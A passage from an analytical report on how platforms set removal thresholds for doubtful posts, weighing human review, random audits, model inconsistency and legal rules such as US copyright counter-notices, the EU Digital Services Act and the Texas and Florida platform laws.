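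Good results on one kind of material may not carry over to another. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) trained three hate-speech classifiers on one set of tweets. The classifiers were about 85% accurate on new tweets from that set, but only about 63% on tweets from a similar set. Hu's benchmark is entirely in English and has no breakdown by dialect, so a low calibration error on it is no evidence that a model works in Arabic.

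### Sending doubtful posts to people

Software can decline to make a prediction in some cases. Researchers call this a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on it back to 1970, when C. K. Chow published the best-known rule for using it.

Suppose every mistake costs 1 and handing a post to a person costs c. If a post has a probability p of being unlawful, leaving it up costs p on average and removing it costs 1 − p. The software should therefore hand the post over when both costs are higher than c, which means when

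c < p < 1 − c

If c is 0.2, the software removes posts with probabilities above 80%, leaves up those below 20% and passes on the rest. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter far from the cut-offs. Here, 88% and 96% both lead to removal. Small errors near the cut-offs do change decisions, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the probabilities are wrong.

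Suppose the platform in the five-group example automatically removes only the posts scored at 95%, sends the 16,000 posts scored at 30% or 60% to reviewers who are right 90% of the time, and leaves up the rest.

| Policy | Lawful posts removed | Unlawful posts left up | Posts reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove above 5% | 27,600 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Remove above 50% | 2,600 | 6,200 | 0 |
| Remove the 95% group, review the 60% and 30% groups | 1,140 | 3,860 | 16,000 |

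The reviewers wrongly remove 940 of the 9,400 lawful posts they see and miss 660 of the 6,600 unlawful ones. The software wrongly removes another 200 posts from the top group and leaves up 3,200 unlawful posts in the bottom two. Both kinds of mistake are less common than with a 50% threshold, as precision rises from 74% to 90% and recall from 54% to 72%.

The platform pays for about four reviews for each mistake it avoids. At one minute per post, the reviews take 267 hours. They also delay the removal of 3,600 unlawful posts in the 60% group. The software would have deleted these at once under a 50% threshold, but now they stay up until somebody reviews them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models this problem as a queue in which sending more posts to reviewers slows down every decision.

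Reviewing more posts wouldn't help in this example. In the 10% group, the reviewers would catch 1,800 unlawful posts but wrongly remove 1,800 lawful ones. In the 95% group, they would save 180 lawful posts but leave up 380 unlawful ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time reduces mistakes only among posts with a 10% to 90% probability of being unlawful.

Review can also raise the threshold for automatic removal when missed posts are much worse than wrongful removals. One of Yadav's examples assigns a loss of 5 to a missed post, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a review. Without reviewers, the best threshold for automatic removal is 17%. If reviewers always decide correctly, the software should leave up posts scoring below 10%, send those between 10% and 50% to review, and automatically remove only those above 50%.

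These benefits depend on sending the right posts to review. Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at the moderation company Zefr, trained a second model to predict when a language model would make a moderation mistake (*LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026). On about 900 test items, GPT-4o mini's mistakes cost $127 without any review. The best simple rule based on the model's confidence sent 331 items to reviewers and raised the total cost to $132. The second model sent 148 and cut the total cost to $38. The savings were smaller on a set of videos in 12 languages, and some language models showed none.

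A classifier's scores alone won't identify every post that needs human review. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones, such as a post using slang that didn't exist when the classifier was trained. A classifier may give a novel post a very confident score, so the platform also needs a way to detect unfamiliar material. It could also send all posts of certain kinds to reviewers; *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives the example of messages containing sarcasm or humor.

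### Whose harm sets the threshold

Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a mistake on the business the company would lose when customers left, and used the same figure for wrongful removals and missed posts. That makes sense for a business, but it leaves out most of the harm to the post's author, its readers and anyone the post injures. A fair threshold uses the same formula as before but replaces the platform's own losses with the total harm from each mistake. Those harms vary widely, so the threshold should differ between categories of content.

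Software should immediately remove an image that exactly matches a known image of child abuse, because the match is almost certainly correct and the harm from leaving the image up is severe. But when a restaurant owner complains that a customer's review falsely describes rats in the kitchen, software can't tell from the text whether there were rats. If the review has a 40% chance of being false, and wrongly removing it would do as much harm as wrongly leaving it up, the review should stay up while somebody asks both sides for evidence.

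A low threshold for removal can be right when the harm is serious and hard to undo. Suppose leaving up an intimate image shared without consent does 30 times as much harm as removing one shared with consent. A platform should then hide any image with more than about a 3% chance of being non-consensual. It should hide an image with a 10% chance, even though nine out of ten such images will have been shared with consent. It should then investigate quickly and restore the lawful images, whereas it should investigate the restaurant review before deciding whether to remove it.

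### Speed and reversible measures

Truong and colleagues simulated how delays in removing illegal posts affect their spread. In the simulation, about 10,000 accounts post messages and share those they see, through follower links taken from real Twitter data. At each step, every illegal post has the same chance of being taken down. Removal within nine hours on average almost stopped the spread of illegal posts, while an average delay of one day cut views by only about 60%. Beyond about 46 days, removal made almost no difference.

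By a rough calculation from these results, deleting the 60% group at once in the five-group example would prevent about 95% of the views of 3,600 unlawful posts, equivalent to all the views of 3,420 posts. Reviewing the 60% and 30% groups within a day on average would prevent about 60% of the views of the 5,940 unlawful posts that reviewers caught, equivalent to all the views of about 3,560 posts. Review would therefore prevent slightly more exposure, while wrongly removing 940 lawful posts from these groups instead of 2,400. If reviews took a week, instant deletion would probably prevent much more exposure.

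This comparison assumes that the simulation's averages apply to each post. The simulation also leaves out wrongful removals and assumes that illegal posts are no more appealing than lawful ones. If illegal posts spread faster, delay does more damage than these figures suggest.

Platforms can limit that damage by showing doubtful posts to fewer people until somebody reviews them, as Truong and colleagues recommend. They can also put a post behind a warning screen, stop people from sharing it, or withhold its advertising income. If the post turns out to be lawful, the platform can lift the restriction.

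Reversing a measure doesn't always undo the harm. A day of reduced visibility hardly matters for a recipe, but it can make an announcement of that evening's protest worthless. In the example, the platform would restrict 9,400 lawful posts to slow the spread of 6,600 unlawful ones. Users may not notice that fewer people are seeing their posts, so they may not complain. Restricting a lawful post also has fewer drawbacks for a platform than deleting it, so the platform has a reason to restrict posts too readily. These measures therefore need time limits and published error rates of their own.

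Faster review can't remove all of the delay, because many illegal posts stay up for a long time before anyone reports or detects them. Truong and colleagues' estimates also suggest that platforms don't consistently remove more harmful posts sooner. TikTok took an average of one day to remove posts that endangered children and 54 days to remove fraud, but YouTube took 88 days for child endangerment and 12 for hate speech. Differences in how the platforms find and classify posts may explain part of this.

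### Random audits

To measure its error rate, a platform has to pick posts at random from everything it removed and everything it left up, and have experts judge them. Appeals can't supply this rate, for the reasons given earlier. Records of past reviews can't either, because reviewers see only the posts that software selects for them, as Lykouris and Weng point out.

The number of posts needed to estimate an error rate e to within a margin d, 95% of the time, is

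n = 1.96² × e × (1 − e) / d²

If about 5% of removals are wrong, estimating that rate to within one percentage point requires a sample of about 1,825 removals. The required sample is practically the same size whether the platform removed one million posts or 100 million.

Posts left up are harder to audit because so few of them are unlawful. If 0.3% are unlawful, a random sample of 1,825 will contain only five or six. The platform can get a better estimate by sampling higher-scoring posts at a higher rate and weighting the results to correct for this. In the five-group example, it could check 1,000 of the 20,000 posts scored at 10% and 1,000 of the 60,000 scored at 2%. Each post in the first sample then represents 20 posts, and each in the second represents 60. If the auditors find 100 unlawful posts in the first sample and 20 in the second, the estimated total is 100 × 20 + 20 × 60, or 3,200.

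*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) used this kind of sampling to correct a classifier's scores. Researchers checked 4,549 passages, using separate parts of the sample to fit the correction, estimate error rates and validate the result. The raw scores were much too high for rare categories. The correction improved the scores in 10 of 11 categories, but in one category the corrected scores still implied a rate of 25.0%, when the observed rate was 15.6%. A platform that corrects its scores should therefore test the result on new examples.

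Auditors also make mistakes, which can distort the results badly when the true error rate is low. Suppose 5% of removals are wrong and the auditors are right 90% of the time. They will identify 90% of the wrongful removals but also call 10% of the correct ones wrong, so the audit will report an error rate of 14%. If three such auditors judge each post independently and the majority decides, the reported rate falls to about 7.5%. Auditors therefore need more time and expertise than ordinary reviewers, and they shouldn't know what the platform decided.

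A full audit would need a separate sample for each language and category. Covering the EU's 24 official languages and five categories of content would mean sampling 219,000 removals, or about 0.2% of what TikTok removed in the EU in the first half of 2026. That would be affordable for a large platform but not for a small forum.

### Disputed answers, inconsistent models and incomparable harms

All of these methods assume that each post has a correct answer, but people often disagree about what it is. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,553 Instagram comments that most annotators had judged to be cyberbullying. All five annotators agreed on the severity of only 4.1% of them. The annotators were paid online workers grading severity, and lawyers applying a statute might agree more often. Still, a calibration error measured against the majority's answer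 can be misleading when only three of five annotators chose that answer.

One solution is to calibrate scores to the spread of legal opinion, so that a score of 60% means about six in ten qualified lawyers would call the post unlawful. A platform can measure that spread, but it can't use the result to settle whose view should count. Bisharat and colleagues tested the approach on texts that men and women had labeled for irony. The model matched both groups' judgments better than one trained on majority answers, but the gap in accuracy between the groups remained.

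Disputed posts should go to people who can give reasons for their decisions, and ultimately to courts. Finding those posts is difficult because a model can be very confident about a comment that divides people. In Yadav's study, using the model's confidence to tell a comment that strongly divided raters from one that didn't worked only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Asking the model separately about insults, threats, obscenity and similar features raised this to 75%. But the method was hardly better than chance on a second dataset about hate speech, so a platform would have to test it on its own posts.

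Models that perform equally well can classify the same post differently. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 versions of one toxicity classifier that differed only in their random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. At least two versions classified the same post differently for about 34% of the posts, including some on which all the human annotators agreed. These conflicts were more common for posts attacking LGBTQ people than for posts attacking women or men.

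The 34% figure exaggerates how much the outcome for a user depends on chance, because it grows as researchers add more versions. On average, any two versions disagreed on 8.3% of posts, which is a better estimate of how many decisions would change if a platform replaced one version with another. Most of the posts also came from datasets designed to be difficult for software. Still, at a rate of 8.3%, a platform that handles millions of posts would make many arbitrary decisions. It could reduce them by running several versions and sending the posts they disagree on to reviewers. Such software can be very cheap, since the model Yadav tested costs about $25 per million comments.

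The hardest objection is that harm to speech and harm to safety have no common scale. Lammerts and colleagues tried to build one by asking people how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets. On the scale they preferred, missed hate speech averaged −28 and wrongful flagging −17. They write in their discussion that users minded wrongful flagging more, which contradicts these figures. With these averages as the weights for the two errors, the threshold formula gives a removal threshold of 37%.

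But the participants also rated correct decisions, giving +18 for catching hate speech and +36 for leaving harmless tweets alone. If those ratings are included, the threshold rises to 53%, so the same survey supports two quite different policies. The survey also measured the opinions of onlookers, who may feel differently from people whose posts a platform deletes or the targets of hateful posts.

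A platform still has to choose a threshold, and every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed post and the harm of a wrongful removal. If platforms published their thresholds for each category, people could argue about those ratios directly. They might not need to agree on an exact number, because in the five-group example without reviewers, anyone who thinks a missed post is between 0.67 and 2.33 times as bad as a wrongful removal would remove the same posts.

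## Legal rules that make wrongful removal costly

The law can raise a platform's removal threshold by increasing what the platform loses when it removes a lawful post (B in the earlier formula) or by reducing the expected penalty for leaving an unlawful one up (L). When B is $1 and L is $19, the threshold is 5%. Raising B to $19 or cutting L to $1 would move it to 50%. Several laws already try to do one or the other, but most have changed platforms' costs very little.

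### Counter-notices in US copyright law

A counter-notice lowers L, because a host that restores the post keeps its safe harbor if the copyright owner doesn't sue.

The counter-notice procedure does much less to make wrongful removal costly for the host. A host that ignores a counter-notice loses its immunity from claims by the uploader, but the uploader rarely has a good claim, because most terms of service let the host remove whatever it likes.

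Uploaders seldom send counter-notices, partly because of what a counter-notice must include. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists contact details, consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, and a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake.

The best-known dispute shows how the formalities work. In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". An assistant in Universal's legal department added it to a notice covering more than 200 videos, and YouTube took it down. Lenz sent a counter-notice within two days of hearing about the removal, but Universal objected that she hadn't properly acknowledged the penalty of perjury. She found lawyers who would work for free and sent a second counter-notice. YouTube restored the video in mid-July, about six weeks after telling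 her it had been removed.

Letting hosts restore posts at once, instead of after 10 to 14 business days, would help people like Lenz, but it would also let a pirate keep a new film online during the weeks when it earns the most.

### Why liability for false notices rarely deters

Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" in a notice that material is infringing must pay damages under section 512(f). The sender pays these damages, so they change neither B nor L for the platform. The rule can still reduce wrongful removals by making notices more accurate, which matters when platforms grant nearly all of them.

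Lenz sued Universal under this provision. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (amended 2016), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But a sender who honestly believes that a video is not fair use is not liable, even if the belief is wrong. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing misrepresentation, but only if the sender believed fair use was highly probable. Lenz couldn't show that Universal believed this.

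Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part, would have ruled for Lenz without a trial. He thought a sender that knows it hasn't found out whether its statement is true should count as making a knowing misrepresentation. Universal's guidelines for reviewing videos did not mention fair use.

The court did let Lenz seek nominal damages, a token sum for someone who has lost no money. Techdirt's *Big, Confusing Mess Of A Fair Use Decision Over DMCA Takedowns* argues that this means almost nothing when honest belief is a complete defence. A copyright owner can collect at least $750 per infringed work without proving any loss, while a wronged uploader must prove what the sender believed and may win only a dollar. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018, eleven years after the video came down.

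The provision has occasionally worked. Diebold, a maker of voting machines, paid $125,000 in 2004 after sending notices about internal emails that its critics had published. But Loren (2011) found that early misrepresentation claims had done little to stop abuse. The blogging company Automattic reported that about 10% of the copyright notices it received were formally complete but targeted clear fair uses or uncopyrightable material, or contained clear misrepresentations, according to EFF (2020), whose lawyers represented Lenz.

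The Copyright Claims Board's *I Want to File a Misrepresentation Claim* explains that uploaders can now also bring these claims before the Board, a small-claims tribunal. This is cheaper than a federal lawsuit, but the other side can opt out.

Congress could instead make senders liable for careless takedown notices. The main objection is that fair use is hard to judge, so a photographer without a lawyer might be afraid to report a real infringement. Applying the stricter duty only to companies that send millions of notices would avoid most of that problem.

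### Reasons and appeals in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for restricting their posts. Users then have six months to appeal to the platform for free, and the platform cannot leave the decision entirely to software. Platforms must also warn and then suspend people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices.

Written reasons cost a platform very little once software produces them. An appeal costs more because a person has to review it. If each review costs $2 in staff time and users appeal 5% of wrongful removals, B rises by 10 cents. Suspending abusive complainants doesn't change B, but it reduces the number of bad notices, which liability for misrepresentation is also meant to do.

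Users often win these appeals, as Pingen reports, but the platform reviews its own decisions and normally owes nothing for a mistaken removal. Under the Act, users can claim compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of its duties, but a mistaken removal is not in itself a breach.

### Who pays for dispute settlement

The independent bodies that hear disputes under Article 21 of the Act are the closest real equivalent of the dispute body in the laboratory maze game. Users pay them nothing or a nominal fee. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine such bodies in eight EU countries.

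In the game, a provider paid the creator only when it lost. Under Article 21, the platform normally pays the body's fee whether it wins or loses. Under one body's price list, ADR Center's *Service Fees*, the platform pays all the costs of the procedure. The fee therefore depends more on whether a decision is challenged than on whether it was wrong. People can also challenge a platform's refusal to remove a post, so the same fee can add to L.

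Few disputes get that far. User Rights, a body in Berlin, received 8,749 cases in its 2025 reporting period, and Appeals Centre Europe received over 24,000 over a similar period. Users contest roughly 80 million decisions a year through the platforms' own procedures, so perhaps one in 2,500 goes on to one of these two bodies. At €100 per case, the fee would add about 4 cents to the average cost of a contested decision, and even less to the average cost of a wrongful removal, because many users never contest theirs.

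Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions. At TikTok, the final outcome matched User Rights' view in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% at Meta. Those figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so Meta probably carried out an even smaller share of the rulings against it.

User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but that is a poor measure of how often platforms are wrong. In two thirds of the cases where a platform should have supplied a restricted post for review, User Rights had to decide with incomplete information, and it nearly always decided for the user. Platforms lost 72.1% of the cases that received a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo also work for User Rights, whose income depends on these disputes.

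Binding decisions would help users who complain, but they would do less to prevent wrongful removals, because a platform loses almost nothing by restoring a lawful post. Making the platform pay the user, as in the game, would do more to prevent them.

One objection to the system is that the user chooses the dispute settlement body and the platform pays, so a body known for siding with users may attract more business. The risk that this leads to too little removal seems small, since people who want a post taken down can use the same bodies. *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement* (Tar, 2026) reports that the European Commission has commissioned a study of the bodies, including their costs and whether their outcomes can be enforced across borders.

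### Limits on copyright filters

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the EU Court of Justice upheld Article 17 of the copyright directive but limited how platforms may filter uploads. It held that a filter would violate freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones, and that the law cannot require a platform to block an upload in advance if the platform would have to assess for itself whether the upload was legal.

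The ruling lowers L for doubtful uploads, such as possible parodies, because a platform should not be liable for failing to block them in advance. Its weakness is that the court set no maximum error rate. In a test by Arnórsson and colleagues, Content ID made claims on 45% of the free classical recordings, but even that doesn't clearly break the rule, because most Content ID claims leave the video up.

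Germany's law is more precise and presumes that an upload is lawful if it combines less than half of someone else's work with other material and uses only a small amount. For non-commercial uploads, that means up to 15 seconds of video or sound, 160 characters of text, or a 125-kilobyte image. An uploader can also flag a longer extract as legally permitted, for instance as a quotation.

Suppose 12 seconds of a pop song play in the background of the protest video from the start of this report. The platform must leave the video up and pay rightsholders for such short uses. If it receives a complaint, it must decide within a week, and it is not liable for keeping the video up in the meantime. A trusted rightsholder can still get an upload blocked immediately if a person has checked it, the presumption looks wrong, and the upload would do serious commercial harm.

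A 15-second limit is easy for software to apply, and it removes the vagueness that can make platforms too cautious. But those 15 seconds may be the most valuable part of a work, such as the only goal in a football match. Brieske and Peukert also found that platforms were slow to offer uploaders a clear way to flag lawful uses.

### German court orders to restore posts

German users can also sue a platform for breaking its contract with them. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ordered Facebook to restore posts it had removed as hate speech. The court accepted that Facebook could forbid posts that the law allows, which settled a disagreement between courts in Munich and Dresden. But it ruled that Facebook's terms had to promise users notice of a removal, the reason for it, and a chance to respond and get a new decision. For account suspensions, the notice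 had to come in advance. Facebook's April 2018 terms promised none of this, so the court held the clauses on removal and suspension invalid.

A ruling like this raises B by the legal costs and the work of restoring posts. It has a limited effect on later removals, because a platform that fixes its procedure can remove the same post again. The judgment also came more than three years after those terms were adopted, when few people would still be reading the posts.

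The court's approach carries little risk of leaving illegal material up. A rule requiring platforms to keep every lawful post would be riskier, because reviewers would have to decide whether each insult was a crime before deleting it.

### State laws against removal in the US

Texas and Florida went further in 2021 by restricting removals directly. Texas's HB 20 bars platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users from removing posts because of the viewpoint they express. Users can sue for a court order and their legal costs, but not for damages, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Florida's SB 7072 restricts platforms from banning political candidates, with fines of up to $250,000 a day. It also requires platforms to apply their own standards consistently, and a user can claim up to $100,000 if they don't.

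Sums like that could make removing a lawful post cost a platform more than leaving up an unlawful one. Suppose a platform has a one in 2,800 chance of paying $100,000 for each lawful post it removes. B would rise from $1 to about $37, and with L at $19 the removal threshold would rise from 5% to 66%. In the five-group example, the platform would remove 200 lawful posts instead of 27,600, but leave up 9,800 unlawful ones instead of 1,200.

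Section 230 already keeps L close to zero for most claims over users' posts in the United States. Platforms therefore face little legal pressure to remove those posts, and a penalty for removal would mainly counteract their own rules and their advertisers' wishes.

Trade groups for the platforms challenged both laws under the First Amendment, arguing that choosing which posts to carry is a form of speech. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Moody* (2021) supports the challenge to the Florida law by comparing this choice to a newspaper's control over what it prints.

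A federal appeals court agreed with Texas that platforms are more like conduits for other people's messages, and that the state has an important interest in protecting the free exchange of ideas. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the conduit view of feeds such as Facebook's. It held that the First Amendment protects platforms when they compile posts under their own standards, and that a state may not interfere to create what it considers a better ideological balance. But it sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

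Florida then argued that algorithms choose posts by users' viewing habits, without human judgement. In *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected this argument because people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them. But he wrote that a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them engaged might be subject to regulation that would be unconstitutional elsewhere.

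Hinkle also thought the consistency rule was probably too vague, at least for some platforms. He added that it would be hard to call a pre-programmed algorithm's decision inconsistent. But Gomez and colleagues' experiment implies that a platform could treat identical posts differently just by updating its software.

Neither state has been able to enforce its main restrictions. In June 2026, Hinkle refused to decide the Florida case without a trial. Atkins (2026), in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*, reported that Hinkle would hear the case in September without a jury. No ruling appears to have followed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton* lists the Texas case as ongoing.

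The free-speech objection should be weaker against a law that penalizes only removals prompted by baseless legal complaints, because a platform that deletes a post for fear of a lawsuit is not expressing a view about the post.

### Penalties in both directions, actual harm and delayed liability

Suppose leaving up an unlawful post does twice as much harm as removing a lawful one, so that a fair threshold is 33%. The table applies different penalties to the five-group example. The platform also loses $1 of its own on each wrongful removal, and the cost column includes that loss.

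| Penalty per unlawful post left up | Penalty per lawful post removed | Threshold | Lawful posts removed | Unlawful posts left up | Total cost to platform | Most it would pay to check a post scored at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $19 | None | 5% | 27,600 | 1,200 | $50,400 | $0.70 |
| $19 | $8.50 | 33% | 2,600 | 6,200 | $142,500 | $5.70 |
| $4 | $1 | 33% | 2,600 | 6,200 | $30,000 | $1.20 |
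| $2 | None | 33% | 2,600 | 6,200 | $15,000 | $0.60 |
| None before a ruling | None | 100% | 0 | 13,600 | $0 | $0 |

Penalizing both errors can produce a fair threshold and give the platform a strong reason to pay for accuracy. But adding a large penalty for wrongful removals to an already large one for missed posts can make it cheaper for the platform to stop accepting posts of this kind. In the second row, the platform's costs reach $142,500, while closing the category would lose it only $86,400, or $1 for each lawful post. The penalties in the third row give the same threshold without making closure the cheaper option.

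A regulator could use random audits to estimate how many lawful posts a platform removes and how many unlawful posts it leaves up, then fine the platform for the totals. But posts left up are harder to audit, so the regulator might find most of the wrongful removals and few of the missed unlawful posts. The platform would then set its threshold for removal too high.

Basing damages on actual harm could produce the result in the fourth row. In copyright, the owner's actual loss would replace statutory damages, so a platform could no longer owe thousands of dollars for a few seconds of music in a home video. But small losses are hard to prove and rarely worth a lawsuit. If the harm is $2 but only one victim in ten sues, L is 20 cents, the threshold rises to 83%, and the platform leaves up 9,800 unlawful posts. Lower fixed damages for hosts that made a reasonable decision about a doubtful post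 would reduce this problem, because owners would still not have to prove their losses.

The last row shows the effect of delaying liability until a court has ruled. In Canada, a host must forward a copyright owner's notice to the uploader, but it generally keeps its protection from liability until it knows that a court has found infringement. The *Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability*, which civil-society groups published in 2015, recommend that the law require removal only after a court order. Brazil still has such a rule for defamation.

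This approach removes the legal reason to delete doubtful posts, but it carries the greatest risk of too little removal. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, removal hardly mattered after about 46 days, and many lawsuits last far longer. For an intimate image, a ruling after two months would be nearly worthless. A delay is easier to justify for the restaurant review about rats in the kitchen, because nobody can judge the claim without evidence.

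A neutral body could rule faster than a court, and it would have fewer cases if it heard only those where the uploader defended the post. The platform would remove a reported post if the uploader didn't reply. If the uploader did reply, the platform could leave the post up without being liable for it until the body decided. Fraudsters would defend every post, so uploaders would need to give a verified name or pay a deposit, which would discourage some honest people too.
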